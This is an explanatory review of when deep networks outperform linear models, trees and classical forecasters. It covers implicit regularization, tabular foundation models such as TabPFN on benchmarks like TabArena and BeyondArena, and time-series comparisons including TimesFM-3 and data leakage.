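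Deep networks often behave as if they had a penalty for complexity even when nobody has added one, an effect called implicit regularization. Many researchers credit stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using a small random batch of examples at a time. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, disagrees. He cites experiments in which gradient descent on the whole data set did nearly as well, and others in which researchers drew weights at random until some fit the data and still got competitive predictions. In his view, weight settings that fit the data and predict well vastly outnumber those that fit it and predict badly, and adding parameters increases the imbalance. He concedes that researchers do not yet know exactly why.

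In benign overfitting, a network fits its training examples perfectly, noise included, and still predicts new cases well. An influential 2016 experiment showed that networks able to memorize images with random labels could also learn to recognize new images when trained on the real labels. Wilson argues that this behavior is not peculiar to deep learning. He takes a polynomial of degree 150 and penalizes each term more heavily the higher its power. The polynomial fits simple data with a simple curve, and it can also fit pure noise exactly. He also describes a Gaussian process, an older statistical method, that fitted photographs with deliberately wrong labels perfectly and still predicted reasonably well, though its accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong labels rose.

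As a model grows, its error on new data may fall, rise to a peak at about the size where it can just fit every training example, and then fall again. This pattern is called double descent. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) attributes the second fall to well-chosen inductive biases, and notes that double descent has been studied in linear models as well as deep networks. Wilson traces the first reports to 1989.

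Critics cannot infer from a network's size that it will overfit. But benign overfitting is no special reason to choose a network either, because a linear model with a sensible penalty can have the same protection. A model can also combine flexibility with a preference for simplicity. Wilson tested polynomials on three problems at various sample sizes. In every case, a penalized polynomial of degree 15 did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalized polynomial of degree 15.

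Wilson does consider feature learning relatively distinctive of neural networks. A polynomial model computes $w\cdot\phi(x)$, a weighted sum of features fixed in advance. A network computes $w\cdot\phi(x,v)$ and fits both the weights $w$ and the parameters $v$ that shape the features. His example is predicting the angle of a face in a photograph. Two faces at the same angle may differ in almost every pixel, so comparing raw pixels makes them look unrelated, while a network can learn features that are similar for both. Patient records leave less room for improvement through feature learning.

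Pre-training is another way to reduce the amount of data a large model needs. If other data have already settled 990 of the 1,000 parameters in the worked example, the new data need only determine the remaining 10. This helps only if the earlier problem has something in common with the new one. Buckman's *Deep Learning Is Better Than Linear Regression* shows a similar effect in an artificial setting, with 250 examples of one task and 25,000 of a similar one. Training only on the second task failed completely on the first, but training a large network on both gave better predictions on the first than training on the 250 examples alone.

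### Looking for a simple model among many good ones

Cynthia Rudin, Lesia Semenova and Ronald Parr argue that an accurate simple model often exists. They consider the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose loss is within a small margin of the best.

They argue that if chance decides much of the outcome, even the best model makes many errors, and many quite different models do almost as well. The Pima records fit this description, since a linear method from the 1930s did almost as well on them as the best method Hand could find.

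They then argue that a large set of good models probably contains a simple one. Imagine all possible models as points in a space, with similar models close together and simple ones scattered throughout. A small set of good models could easily fall between the simple ones, but a large set probably includes at least one. This is the weakest step in the argument because it depends on how the simple models are distributed. If they are all clustered in one part of the space, a large set of good models elsewhere would contain none.

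Theory supports only the conclusion that a simple model is worth looking for. The search may waste some time, but it may also give a doctor a model that she can check by hand. Holte's one-attribute rules had both outcomes, coming close to the accuracy of a decision-tree program on most of his data sets but falling far behind on two.

Photographs are a much harder case. People mostly agree on whether a picture shows a cat, so the labels contain little noise, and the 2012 ImageNet network was far more accurate than its rivals. The good models also don't seem to include simple ones, since nobody has found a short formula in pixel brightness that recognizes cats reliably. Even so, there can be many good models, though all the known ones are large networks. Wilson describes experiments in which researchers trained the same network from different starting points and found paths between the solutions.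 Training loss stayed near zero along these paths, although the models on them made different predictions.

"Simple" also has two meanings. Wilson calls a network simple if it compresses into a small file, which can be true of a model with millions of weights that nobody can read. Rudin, Semenova and Parr want a model that people can understand. Having many good models to choose from has a drawback, because models with equal test scores may behave differently on other data.

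### How many examples a network needs

Cheng and colleagues ran a simulation to find the sample size at which 80% of neural networks beat a linear regression with no curved terms. They generated answers to questionnaires with three, five or ten questions, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The outcome depended on the respondents' true, unrounded attitudes. Its formula included linear terms and products of attitudes, and the more complex versions added squares and other curves. Combining these options with three levels of noise and several strengths of effect gave 108 combinations. They trained networks of up to three layers with ten units each, chose the settings from 81 options, and repeated each test 1,000 times.

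A sample of 1,000 was enough for the networks to reach the target in only 15 of the 108 combinations. A sample of 5,000 was enough in 57, and 50,000 was enough in 89. In the other 19, the networks never reached the target, although every combination included a real curve to detect. In each of those 19, at most 22% of the variation in the outcome was predictable, even in principle.

Networks also sometimes beat linear regression by chance when samples were small. In one very noisy combination, 40% of networks beat it with 1,000 examples, but only 15% did with 50,000. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to sampling error and warn that a repeat study might well not find the same advantage.

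The comparison slightly favored the linear model, because Cheng and colleagues fitted it to 100,000 cases regardless of how many the networks received. By the formula above, fitting a linear model with ten questions to 1,000 examples should add error equal to only about 1% of the noise variance, so this advantage matters mainly where just a few percent of the outcome was predictable. A bigger limitation is that they tested only small networks without pre-training, on one kind of data.

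Buckman got the opposite result on a task with 256 inputs. With plenty of data, plain linear regression left 58% of the variation unexplained. Adding squares and products of the inputs, for a total of 33,152 features, cut this to 33%. A small network with about 9,800 parameters cut it to 12%, and a much larger one to 7%. The small network beat every linear model at every sample size. Buckman says he designed the task for teaching, and he recommends linear regression for anyone with very little data and no related task to draw on.

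The break-even formula explains much of the disagreement, though it is only a rough guide outside least squares. In the worked example, the noise was 20 times as large as the missing curve, so the model needed 20 examples per extra parameter to break even. In Buckman's task, noise was at most 7% of the variation and the curve at least 51%, so the break-even point was about one example for every seven extra parameters. Many of the simulated questionnaires were far noisier than Buckman's task.

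### What has to be measured

Theory can rule out bad arguments, such as that a network must predict better because it can represent anything, or must overfit because it has millions of parameters. It can also give a break-even point between the two kinds of model if we know the noise level and the size of the curve the regression misses. But nobody knows these in advance for a real problem. An analyst who knew the curve's shape could add it to the regression, as Cheng and colleagues suggest when the sample is large enough to reveal it. Otherwise the analyst has to fit both kinds of model and compare them on held-back data.

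Theory does help to show how far to trust that comparison. If we test $K$ models on $n$ held-back examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ no model's true error rate exceeds its measured one by more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln K+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Because $K$ enters the formula only through its logarithm, trying many models loosens the error bound only slightly. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that one could choose among 100 million models using 20,000 held-back examples and be more than 99% sure that the measured error was within 3.4 percentage points of the true error. Adding a few simple baselines therefore makes almost no difference to the bound. The number of examples matters much more. With two models and the 256 Pima women, the formula allows a gap of about 10 points at the same confidence level, more than four times the difference between the linear method and the best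 one.

Choosing between methods by their performance on held-out cases relies on future cases resembling the held-out ones. Wolpert observes that scientists accept this practice without debate, even though they argue about almost every other assumption in machine learning and nobody has formalized the assumption behind it.

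## Head-to-head tests on tables of data

Researchers have compared deep networks with conventional methods on dozens of tables at a time, and in one case thousands. Until 2024, gradient-boosted trees usually beat deep networks in these tests. By 2026, the most accurate methods on tables of up to about 100,000 rows were neural networks that developers train once, mostly on artificial tables, and that users apply to their own data without further training.

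### How boosted trees fit a table

On the Pima records, a boosting program starts by giving every woman the score that corresponds to the overall diabetes rate of 35%, which is $\ln(0.35/0.65) = -0.62$. Each woman then has an error, her outcome (1 or 0) minus her predicted probability. It is 0.65 if she developed diabetes and −0.35 if she did not. To grow a tree, the program tries every threshold on every column, keeps the split that lowers the loss most, and repeats the search inside each resulting group. Each final group, or leaf, gets the value

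$$v=\frac{\sum_i (y_i-p_i)}{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)+\lambda},$$

where the sums run over the women in the leaf, $y_i$ is the outcome, $p_i$ the current probability, and $\lambda$ a penalty that shrinks values based on only a few women.

Suppose ten women land in a leaf and six developed diabetes. With $\lambda=0$, the leaf's value is $2.5/2.275$, or about 1.1. Most programs add only a fraction of this, say a tenth, to avoid fitting chance patterns. The ten women's score rises from −0.62 to −0.51, and their predicted probability from 35.0% to 37.5%. The next tree starts from the new probabilities. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, the most widely used programs of this type, use variations of this scheme.

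A decision tree splits on one column at a time and uses only the order of that column's values. Replacing glucose values with their logarithms therefore changes almost nothing, and adding a column of random numbers does little harm, because few splits on it lower the loss.

### Why trees used to win

The best-known test from the period when tree methods dominated is *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?* (2022) by Léo Grinsztajn, Edouard Oyallon and Gaël Varoquaux. They assembled 45 datasets with at least 3,000 rows, fewer than 500 columns and at least ten times as many rows as columns. They left out time series and tables in which a fixed rule determines the answer, such as the value of a poker hand. They compared tree methods with four deep networks, using random search to find good settings for each. On tables of about 10,000 rows, the tree methods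 led both with default settings and after long searches.

The study's lasting value is that the researchers then altered the data to see what would remove the trees' lead. They identified three properties that favor trees:

- **Irrelevant columns.** Deleting the least informative columns narrowed the gap between plain networks and trees, and adding random ones widened it. A plain network mixes all its inputs in its first weighted sums, so it has to learn to ignore the useless ones.
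- **The orientation of the features.** The researchers rotated the data, replacing the original columns with random mixtures of them. Two new columns might be $0.8\times\text{glucose}+0.6\times\text{BMI}$ and $0.8\times\text{BMI}-0.6\times\text{glucose}$. Rotation destroys no information, but the networks now beat the trees. In a real table each column usually means something by itself, which suits a method that splits on one column at a time.
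- **Irregular functions.** When the researchers smoothed the training labels, so that similar rows had similar answers, the trees' accuracy fell markedly and the networks' barely changed. The trees had been fitting real jumps in the data that the networks were missing.

The researchers changed one property at a time, so their results are better evidence about causes than a ranking alone. The results apply to medium-sized tables and to networks trained from scratch on each table.

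Shmuel, Glickman and Lazebnik later found a similar ranking in *A Comprehensive Benchmark of Machine and Deep Learning Across Diverse Tabular Datasets* (2024), which tested 20 methods on 111 datasets with a wider range of sizes, from 43 rows to 245,057. When only tree ensembles and deep networks were compared, CatBoost was best on 19 datasets and the top deep learning system on 11. But AutoGluon, an automated system that combines trees and networks, did best overall, ranking first on 39 datasets.

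### A network trained on artificial tables

TabPFN takes a different approach from all the networks in those studies. Noah Hollmann, Samuel Müller and colleagues published the first version in 2023, and Hollmann later co-founded Prior Labs, the company that now develops it. As Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, training works like this:

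1. A program invents a random mechanism, such as a set of variables in which some depend on others through random functions plus noise.
2. It generates a table from that mechanism, with one variable as the label and others as the columns.
3. It hides the labels of some rows and leaves the rest visible.
4. A transformer receives the whole table and predicts the hidden labels, and gradient descent adjusts its weights to reduce the loss.

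After training the network on millions of such tables, the developers freeze its weights. A hospital can then predict diabetes by giving the network its own labeled records in place of the artificial ones, along with a new patient's measurements. The network returns a probability in a single pass.

This training pushes the network toward a known ideal from Bayesian statistics. Let $D$ be the labeled rows, $x_*$ the new patient's measurements, $y_*$ her unknown outcome and $\phi$ a possible mechanism. The ideal prediction is

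$$p(y_*\mid x_*,D)=\int p(y_*\mid x_*,\phi)\,p(\phi\mid D)\,d\phi.$$

In words, it averages the predictions of every mechanism that might have produced the table, giving more weight to those that fit the labeled rows better. A trained network only approximates this average, and the average is useful only if the invented mechanisms resemble the real one. That isn't guaranteed for data on loans or diabetes, so tests on real tables matter.

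The network can use a new table without changing its weights because of attention, the operation at the heart of a transformer. In Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), the version released in May 2026, the network first compresses each row into a fixed-length list of numbers. It then updates each labeled row using the other labeled rows, and each new row using the labeled ones. At the end it gives each labeled row $n$ a weight $\alpha_n$ that reflects its relevance to the new row, and for a two-category problem the prediction is

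$$p=\sum_n \alpha_n y_n.$$

If three earlier patients have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first two developed diabetes, the prediction is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. The real network averages several sets of weights. The method resembles the old nearest-neighbors method, except that the network learned which patients count as near by training on millions of tables.

TabPFN is another case of reformulation. It turns learning from a table into a supervised problem, in which the input is a labeled table plus a new row and the label is the new row's answer. A shortage of labels no longer limits training, because a program can generate as many artificial tables as the available computing power can process. The artificial tables can also give the network tendencies that are built into trees. For example, boosted trees generate some of the training data for TabICL, a similar model.

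Version 2 of TabPFN was the first to beat tuned boosted trees on standard benchmarks, and size does not explain the breakthrough. It had 7 million parameters for classification, compared with 26 million in version 1 and 60 million in the ImageNet network of 2012. Later versions were larger, with 53 million parameters in TabPFN-3 and 220 million in TabPFN-3.5, so scale probably accounts for some of the more recent gains. The supported table size also grew, from 1,000 rows in version 1 to a million in TabPFN-3.

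### The state of the contest in 2026

TabArena, the benchmark on which well-tuned networks had drawn level with boosted trees in 2025, covers 51 datasets with 500 to 100,000 training rows. It ranks methods by Elo, the rating system from chess. A method whose rating is $\Delta$ points higher should win a head-to-head comparison with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}}.$$

Elo measures how often a method wins, so TabArena also reports improvability, which is how much of a method's error switching to the best method for each dataset would remove. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the September report on its latest model, gives these results. Times are in seconds per 1,000 rows, and "tuned" methods also combine several versions of themselves.

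| Method | Elo | Improvability | Training time | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1866 | 7.0% | 1.8 | 0.44 |
| TabFM (Google) | 1780 | 6.1% | 17.1 | 7.0 |
| TabICLv2 | 1565 | 11.8% | 0.7 | 0.13 |
| RealMLP, an ordinary network, tuned | 1474 | 14.3% | 2,951 | 12.0 |
| LightGBM, tuned | 1404 | 16.4% | 417 | 2.6 |
| CatBoost, tuned | 1394 | 16.1% | 1,346 | 0.34 |
| XGBoost, default settings | 1203 | 20.1% | 1.9 | 0.12 |

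By the Elo formula, TabPFN-3.5 should beat tuned CatBoost about 94% of the time, but it removes only about a tenth of CatBoost's error. The error estimate comes from comparing both models with the best available method, which would remove 16.1% of CatBoost's error and 7.0% of TabPFN-3.5's.

These figures come from the model's maker, and several of TabArena's maintainers now work at Prior Labs. But TabFM and TabICLv2, which other organizations developed, also rank well above every tree method, so the overall result doesn't depend on one company's product.

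Baesens and colleagues, who work outside Prior Labs, compared 33 methods for predicting which borrowers would default, using 14 loan datasets and AUC as the main measure. AUC is the chance that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. TabPFN-3 averaged 0.764, CatBoost 0.750 and logistic regression 0.715. TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost on 13 of the 14 datasets and logistic regression on all 14, even though Baesens and colleagues had tuned the conventional methods and left TabPFN-3 on its default settings. CatBoost won on Home Credit, which has 307,511 loans.

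TabPFN-3's lead over CatBoost is consistent but small. Baesens and colleagues estimate a 57% probability that TabPFN-3 is better and a 43% probability of a practical tie, which they define as any gap under 0.01. The lead was larger when they predicted how much of a loan the bank loses after a default, where TabPFN-3 explained 54% of the variation, CatBoost 49% and linear regression 34%.

The study also found that TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults on all 14 datasets, an error that doesn't show up in the rankings. About 22% of borrowers defaulted, and the model's predictions were too low by an average of 1.4 percentage points. Logistic regression was off by less than 0.1 points on average. A lender that only ranks applicants can ignore this, but a bank that uses the predictions to decide how much capital to set aside would have to correct them first. The study didn't test the models on later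 borrowers, as Hand did with his bank's loans, so it can't show whether TabPFN-3's lead would fade as his tree's did.

Results depend heavily on the model's age. The original TabPFN averaged 0.703 in the same comparison, below logistic regression. A bank that tested foundation models for tables in 2023 and gave up on them was probably right to do so at the time.

*OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a much larger benchmark with 3,030 datasets, found no dominant method, but this contradicts the results above less than it first seems to. On the 1,815 tables small enough for TabPFN version 2, a tree method was best on 31.6%, an ordinary network on 33.9% and TabPFN on 34.5%. The benchmark counted the best of several tree models and the best of several networks, but it included only one TabPFN model, which had the best average rank of any single model. No method was tuned. The TabPFN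 tested was the 2025 version, so its near tie with the others is weak evidence about how its successors would perform.

Jiang and colleagues found that the tables TabPFN won averaged 2,773 rows, compared with 6,144 for those won by trees and 8,260 for those won by ordinary networks. Trees did best where the columns had lopsided distributions, which Jiang and colleagues take as support for the 2022 finding on irregular functions. That explanation is doubtful, because they evened out the distributions of most numerical columns before running any model.

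### Very large tables and unseen groups

The tests on TabArena and on the loan data assume that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. That is reasonable for a bank that wants to find fraud among past transactions, but stopping fraud as it happens requires a model that works on next month's transactions. Similarly, a hospital chain may need a model that works at a hospital it has not yet opened.

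In *Beyond IID*, Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) built BeyondArena, a benchmark designed to include such problems. They reviewed 1,128 datasets and kept 142, with about 100 to a million training rows each. Where the application called for it, they tested on later data or on groups, such as hospitals or customers, that were missing from the training data. They tuned each conventional model by choosing the best of 25 random settings and used the foundation models without tuning.

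At least one foundation model was significantly better than every conventional method on about half of the datasets and matched the best of them on another 20%. The conventional methods were clearly ahead on the remaining 42 datasets. In a statistical analysis, only two properties were linked to worse results for the foundation models, having more than 100,000 training rows and being tested on unseen groups. The foundation models had also seemed to do worse on many other kinds of table, including those tested on later data and those with many columns, but the analysis attributed most of this to size.

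In BeyondArena, TabPFN-3 fell far behind on the 22 largest datasets. A month earlier, Prior Labs had reported that on tables of up to a million rows and 200 columns, it beat boosted trees tuned for eight hours. The results probably differ because the tests used different tables and BeyondArena included stronger competing models, among them tuned neural networks. BeyondArena deserves more weight here because four of its ten authors work for Prior Labs, so a result against the company's own model is unlikely to reflect bias in its favor.

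TabPFN-3.5 has since narrowed the gap. Prior Labs reports that it ranks first overall on BeyondArena, but that tuned ordinary networks still lead on grouped, temporal and large data. On grouped and temporal tables of up to 100,000 rows, it matches the best rivals. Its developers had adjusted the artificial training tables toward the kinds of data on which earlier versions did badly, including grouped data, so the benchmark is a less independent test of this model than of its predecessor.

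Prior Labs also changed the test procedure. BeyondArena removes the column that identifies the group, such as the hospital's code, from some of its grouped tables. Prior Labs put it back for its own models, arguing that conventional methods already benefit from the group structure when they choose their settings. On the grouped tables, excluding the largest, this raised TabPFN-3.5 from sixth place to first. In Prior Labs' tests, Google's TabFM was the only other model to gain, but these tests used only default settings, so the tuned rivals might have gained too.

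In both of BeyondArena's hard cases, neural networks trained in the ordinary way are among the methods that still beat foundation models. These results count against one kind of deep learning, but they provide little support for using logistic regression.

### Tables of a few hundred rows

Very small tables used to be the best case for logistic regression. Ricardo Knauer, Marvin Grimm and Erik Rodner tested this in *PMLBmini* (2024), a collection of 44 two-category datasets with at most 500 rows each. The deep learning models and automated systems of the time, including the first TabPFN, often did not do appreciably better than logistic regression.

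This probably no longer holds as a general rule. On BeyondArena's smallest tables, with 100 to 1,000 training rows, the foundation models did best. Baesens and colleagues cut nine of their larger loan datasets down to various sizes and found that at 750 loans TabPFN-3 had an average AUC of 0.700, compared with 0.677 for CatBoost and 0.673 for logistic regression. At 30,000 loans, its lead over CatBoost had shrunk to 0.009. Its advantage was much greater in predicting the size of losses. With 130 cases, it explained 45% of the variation, compared with 17% for linear regression.

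These were samples from large portfolios, though, and portfolios that start small may behave differently. For default prediction, results on fewer than a few hundred loans were also too noisy to separate the methods clearly. A small team would find it hard to verify a gain of 0.027 in AUC on its own data. With 100 held-back patients, 35 of whom have the disease, the standard error of a single AUC near 0.7 is about 0.06, more than twice the gain. Comparing both models on the same patients reduces but does not remove the uncertainty. A doctor who prefers a formula she can check by hand may reasonably keep it unless the gain is larger.

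Shmuel and colleagues unintentionally give an example of the problem. To predict from a dataset's properties whether trees or deep networks would win on it, they trained a neural network on the 36 datasets with a clear winner. It was right on 31 of them, compared with 29 for logistic regression and 25 for always guessing "trees".

### What the choice of datasets decides

Before large benchmarks existed, small ones gave conflicting results. Jiang and colleagues point to one study of five datasets that favored trees and another of 11 that favored networks. They then drew random subsets from their own collection. In subsets of fewer than 50 datasets, the rankings varied so much that a tree method or an ordinary network sometimes came first, though TabPFN was best on average.

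Adding datasets reduces this kind of chance variation, but it does not correct a biased selection. The 2022 study excluded tables with fewer than 3,000 rows, and TabPFN's first successes came on smaller ones. OmniTabBench kept only datasets on which at least one of four chosen models scored between 0.1 and 0.9, and it used a language model for the initial screening. One sample prompt in the paper pairs a description of earthquake records with the columns of a file of top-rated films. This may be a slip in an appendix, but BeyondArena had people check every dataset in the hope of preventing such errors.

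How researchers split the data can matter as much as which data they choose. When Purucker and colleagues replaced the test on unseen groups with a random split on two of BeyondArena's grouped datasets, between a fifth and a quarter of all pairs of methods changed order. A random split can therefore change which method appears better even when the code has no mistakes.

A benchmark can therefore show how often a method wins on tables like the ones its creators chose, tested the way they chose, and usually on clean rather than corrupted data. Such results are a good reason to try a foundation model early on a table of a few thousand rows, alongside boosted trees and a linear model, but they don't show which method will win on a particular table. In the credit study, the original TabPFN had one of the worst average ranks of the 33 methods, yet it came first on one of the 14 loan datasets.

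## Head-to-head tests on time series and text

Unlike the rows of a patient table, the values in a time series have a fixed order, which carries most of the information. A forecaster takes the last $L$ values of a series, such as a city's hourly electricity use, and predicts the next $H$. The simplest predictors repeat the last value or the value from the same month last year. The main conventional methods, exponential smoothing and ARIMA, date from the 1970s or earlier. Deep networks have had more difficulty outperforming these methods than outperforming older methods on images or speech, although the newest networks now win many comparisons.

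### One layer against the transformers

Around 2020 researchers began adapting the transformer to long-range forecasting. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, compared five of these models with a single linear layer:

$$\hat{x}_{L+h}=\sum_{i=1}^{L} w_{h,i}\,x_i,\qquad h=1,\dots,H.$$

The linear model predicts each future value as a weighted sum of past values, with separate weights for each step ahead. Forecasting 96 hours from the previous 336 takes 32,256 weights, while three of the transformers had 14 to 21 million parameters. The linear model uses the same weights for every series in a data set, so it ignores any relation between roads in the traffic data, which covers 862 sensors. One variant subtracts the last value before applying the weights and adds it back afterward, which helps when a series has drifted to a new level.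 Another fits separate weights to a smoothed trend and to the remainder.

On nine data sets, including traffic, weather and flu-like illness, the best linear model usually had 20% to 50% less squared error than FEDformer, the strongest of the five transformers. On exchange rates, even using the last value as the forecast beat all five.

Part of the explanation is that the transformer papers had chosen weak baselines. These conventional models forecast one step at a time, using each forecast as input for the next, so errors accumulated. The transformers predicted all the steps at once, as does the linear model. Zeng and colleagues suspected that most of the transformers' apparent advantage came from this difference.

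Attention compares every value with every other but doesn't itself track their order, so transformers need extra inputs that mark position. When the researchers randomly shuffled the exchange-rate histories, the linear model's error rose by 27%, but the errors of three transformers changed by only about 0.1%, so those networks were evidently getting almost nothing from the order. On hourly readings from an electrical transformer, which have a clearer daily rhythm, shuffling raised FEDformer's error by 73%, so it did use order when the pattern was obvious.

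The linear model had the advantage of receiving 336 past steps, while the transformers received only 96. Zeng and colleagues defend this by saying that longer histories either didn't help the transformers or made them worse, but the difference mattered in their own results. On the electrical readings, the plain linear model had an error of 0.400 with 96 steps, worse than FEDformer's 0.376. With 336 steps, its error fell to 0.375.

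### The transformers' reply

The best-known reply is PatchTST, which Nie, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) introduced in *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words*. They reasoned that a single hourly reading, unlike a word, means little by itself. PatchTST therefore applies attention to overlapping patches of 16 consecutive readings, which turns 336 steps into 42 patches. It also processes each series separately with shared weights, as the linear model does.

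In forecasts of the traffic data 96 hours ahead, PatchTST had an error of 0.367, about 10% below the linear model's 0.410. Without patches, PatchTST's error was 0.397, and it rose to 0.518 when the history was also cut to 96 steps. PatchTST also beat the linear model on most of the other data sets, most clearly on the large ones. A good part of the transformers' recovery came from two features that the linear model already had, the long history and the separate treatment of each series.

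Later work has made the gap look smaller. Yıldırım (2026), in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, reduced PatchTST to a single narrow layer and found its accuracy broadly comparable to the full model's across eight of the usual data sets. On the traffic data set, its error was 0.390, about midway between the linear model's and the full PatchTST's. Yıldırım suggests that these data sets may not require the rich internal representations that make transformers good at language. That would also explain why linear models are nearly as accurate.

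Some claims made for simple models have also been fragile. Several later linear forecasters each had a small change that supposedly made them better, but *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models* (2024) proved that several popular ones are essentially identical. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026), in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, blame a "metric monoculture", in which the field scores nearly every new model on the same few data sets, at the same horizons, with the same two error measures.

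### Test data that the models had already seen

Foundation models for time series came next. Developers pre-train them on very large collections of series, which may include the series researchers later test them on, a problem the linear models did not have.

Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced the data behind 22 time series foundation models. Of 401 data sets, only 6%, or about 24, had never appeared in any model's pre-training or fine-tuning data. Two of the models were trained on a data set of Australian electricity demand that was used to test how well two others forecast unfamiliar data. The same data can also be renamed, rescaled or shortened in different collections, so developers who try to avoid the overlap can miss it. In documented cases, leakage between training and test data has improved scores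 by more than 50%.

Leakage can also happen when the training and test data share no series. A model trained on the German DAX index through the COVID-19 crash has learned the shape of that crash, so it can reproduce the American S&P 500's fall over the same weeks without any skill at predicting crashes. Removing duplicate data sets would not fix this, because the leak comes from the overlapping dates.

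### TimesFM-3 on series made for the test

Google released TimesFM-3, a transformer with 330 million parameters, on August 31, 2026. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, got around the leakage problem by generating their own test series, which could not have been in anyone's training data. They used nine known processes. The simplest was a series that drifts back toward an average of 100:

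$$y_t-100=0.7\,(y_{t-1}-100)+\text{noise}.$$

If the latest value is 110, the best forecast is 107 for the next step and 104.9 for the one after. ARIMA models generalize this idea by predicting from a weighted sum of recent values and errors, often after replacing the values with the changes between them. Six of the processes matched ARIMA or exponential smoothing, at least in their average behavior. The other three matched neither: a sudden jump in level, growth that flattens out, and demand for a product that sells in only 30% of periods.

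For each process the researchers generated 200 series at each of four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 observations), or 7,200 in all, and forecast the next 12 steps. TimesFM-3 received only the raw numbers. Its rivals were automatic programs for ARIMA and exponential smoothing, an older method called Theta, the average of those three, and the seasonal naive rule, which repeats the value from one cycle earlier. They had the advantage of being told that the seasonal series repeat every 12 steps. The main error measure was

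$$\text{MASE}=\frac{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}|y_{n+h}-\hat y_{n+h}|}{\frac{1}{n-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{n}|y_t-y_{t-m}|},$$

where $n$ is the length of the history and $m$ the length of a cycle (1 if there is none). The denominator is the average error the naive rule would have made on the history, so a score below 1 means a smaller error than that.

Each of the 36 scenarios is a combination of process and length. The table shows each method's error divided by the lowest error in the same scenario, so 1 is the best possible score.

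| Method | Median ratio | Mean ratio | Worst ratio | Where the worst occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.31 | seasonal ARIMA data, 200 observations |
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.03 | 1.14 | 2.22 | seasonal ARIMA data, 24 observations |
| Average of three methods | 1.11 | 1.27 | 3.00 | seasonal ARIMA data, 24 observations |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 1.19 | 1.37 | 3.50 | seasonal ARIMA data, 24 observations |
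| Seasonal naive | 1.20 | 1.47 | 5.65 | flattening growth, 48 observations |
| Theta | 1.25 | 1.61 | 4.69 | seasonal ARIMA data, 200 observations |

TimesFM-3 had the lowest average error in 16 scenarios and a conventional method did in 20, including 10 where the best method was automatic ARIMA. Ebrahim and colleagues also compared TimesFM-3 with each of its five rivals in every scenario. Of the 132 statistically significant differences, 113 favored TimesFM-3. Against automatic ARIMA alone, the count was 11 to 9 in favor of TimesFM-3.

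Most of ARIMA's wins came on seasonal series. On series generated by a seasonal ARIMA process, ARIMA was 21% to 24% more accurate than TimesFM-3 when there were four or more full cycles of data. The seasonal naive rule also beat TimesFM-3 in these cases.

With only two cycles (24 observations), the order reversed, mainly because the automatic programs almost always concluded that they could not estimate a seasonal pattern and fitted a model without one. Even on data that came from an exponential smoothing process, automatic exponential smoothing scored 3.03, compared with 1.14 for the naive rule and 1.15 for TimesFM-3. The researchers had predicted that the correct conventional models would have their largest advantage on these short series.

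The result for intermittent demand shows that error measures can mislead. TimesFM-3 beat all the general-purpose methods by more than 20% on MASE, but a forecast of zero for every period scored even better. MASE is based on absolute error, which rewards forecasting the median, and the median is zero for a product that usually sells nothing. A shop that followed either forecast would keep running out of stock. When the researchers used the average of TimesFM-3's predicted range instead of its median, it did about as well as the plain average of past sales.

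Ebrahim and colleagues froze their protocol before making any forecasts, but the only evidence of the timing is on their own computers, since the first public copy appeared a day later. They defined the worst-case ratios after seeing the results. TimesFM-3's developers trained it partly on artificial series, so its training data may have included similar processes, though not these particular series, and the study's design could not prevent this.

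### Real series

Artificial series are cleaner than real ones, so the researchers ran two further tests. The first used 1,000 monthly series from M4, a 2018 forecasting competition whose entrants' forecasts are public. The score averages two error measures relative to a simple benchmark, so lower is better. The four leading M4 entries scored 0.831 to 0.849, TimesFM-3 0.862, the average of three conventional methods 0.868 and automatic ARIMA 0.891. The overall winner of the competition combined exponential smoothing with a neural network. TimesFM-3, which needs no fitting, matched good specialist methods of 2018 but not the best of them. Nobody can rule out that its training set included some M4 data, which could have improved its score.

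The second test avoided that risk by using 101 monthly macroeconomic series for January 2025 to June 2026, after the documented end of TimesFM-3's training data. Automatic ARIMA had the lowest average MASE, at 0.540, and TimesFM-3 scored 0.607. The difference was not statistically significant, and the medians were closer (0.411 and 0.426). A few bad forecasts account for much of the gap in the averages. For example, TimesFM-3 extrapolated the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates far beyond what happened.

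Automatic ARIMA, the conventional method, took longer to run than TimesFM-3. It tries many candidate models for each series and took 2.4 seconds per series on one processor core, compared with 0.05 seconds for TimesFM-3 using 12 threads on an ordinary processor. The naive rule took 0.003 seconds.

Some benchmarks now rule out leakage by collecting forecasts before the outcomes exist. *TS-Arena* (2025) does this for 186 energy series and *Impermanent* (2026) for activity on the software site GitHub. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range, including weather, river levels and Wikipedia page views. On ten data sets in mid-2026, most of the eight foundation models tested beat ARIMA, exponential smoothing and two simpler rules. One of the eight was a version of TabPFN, the model for tables.

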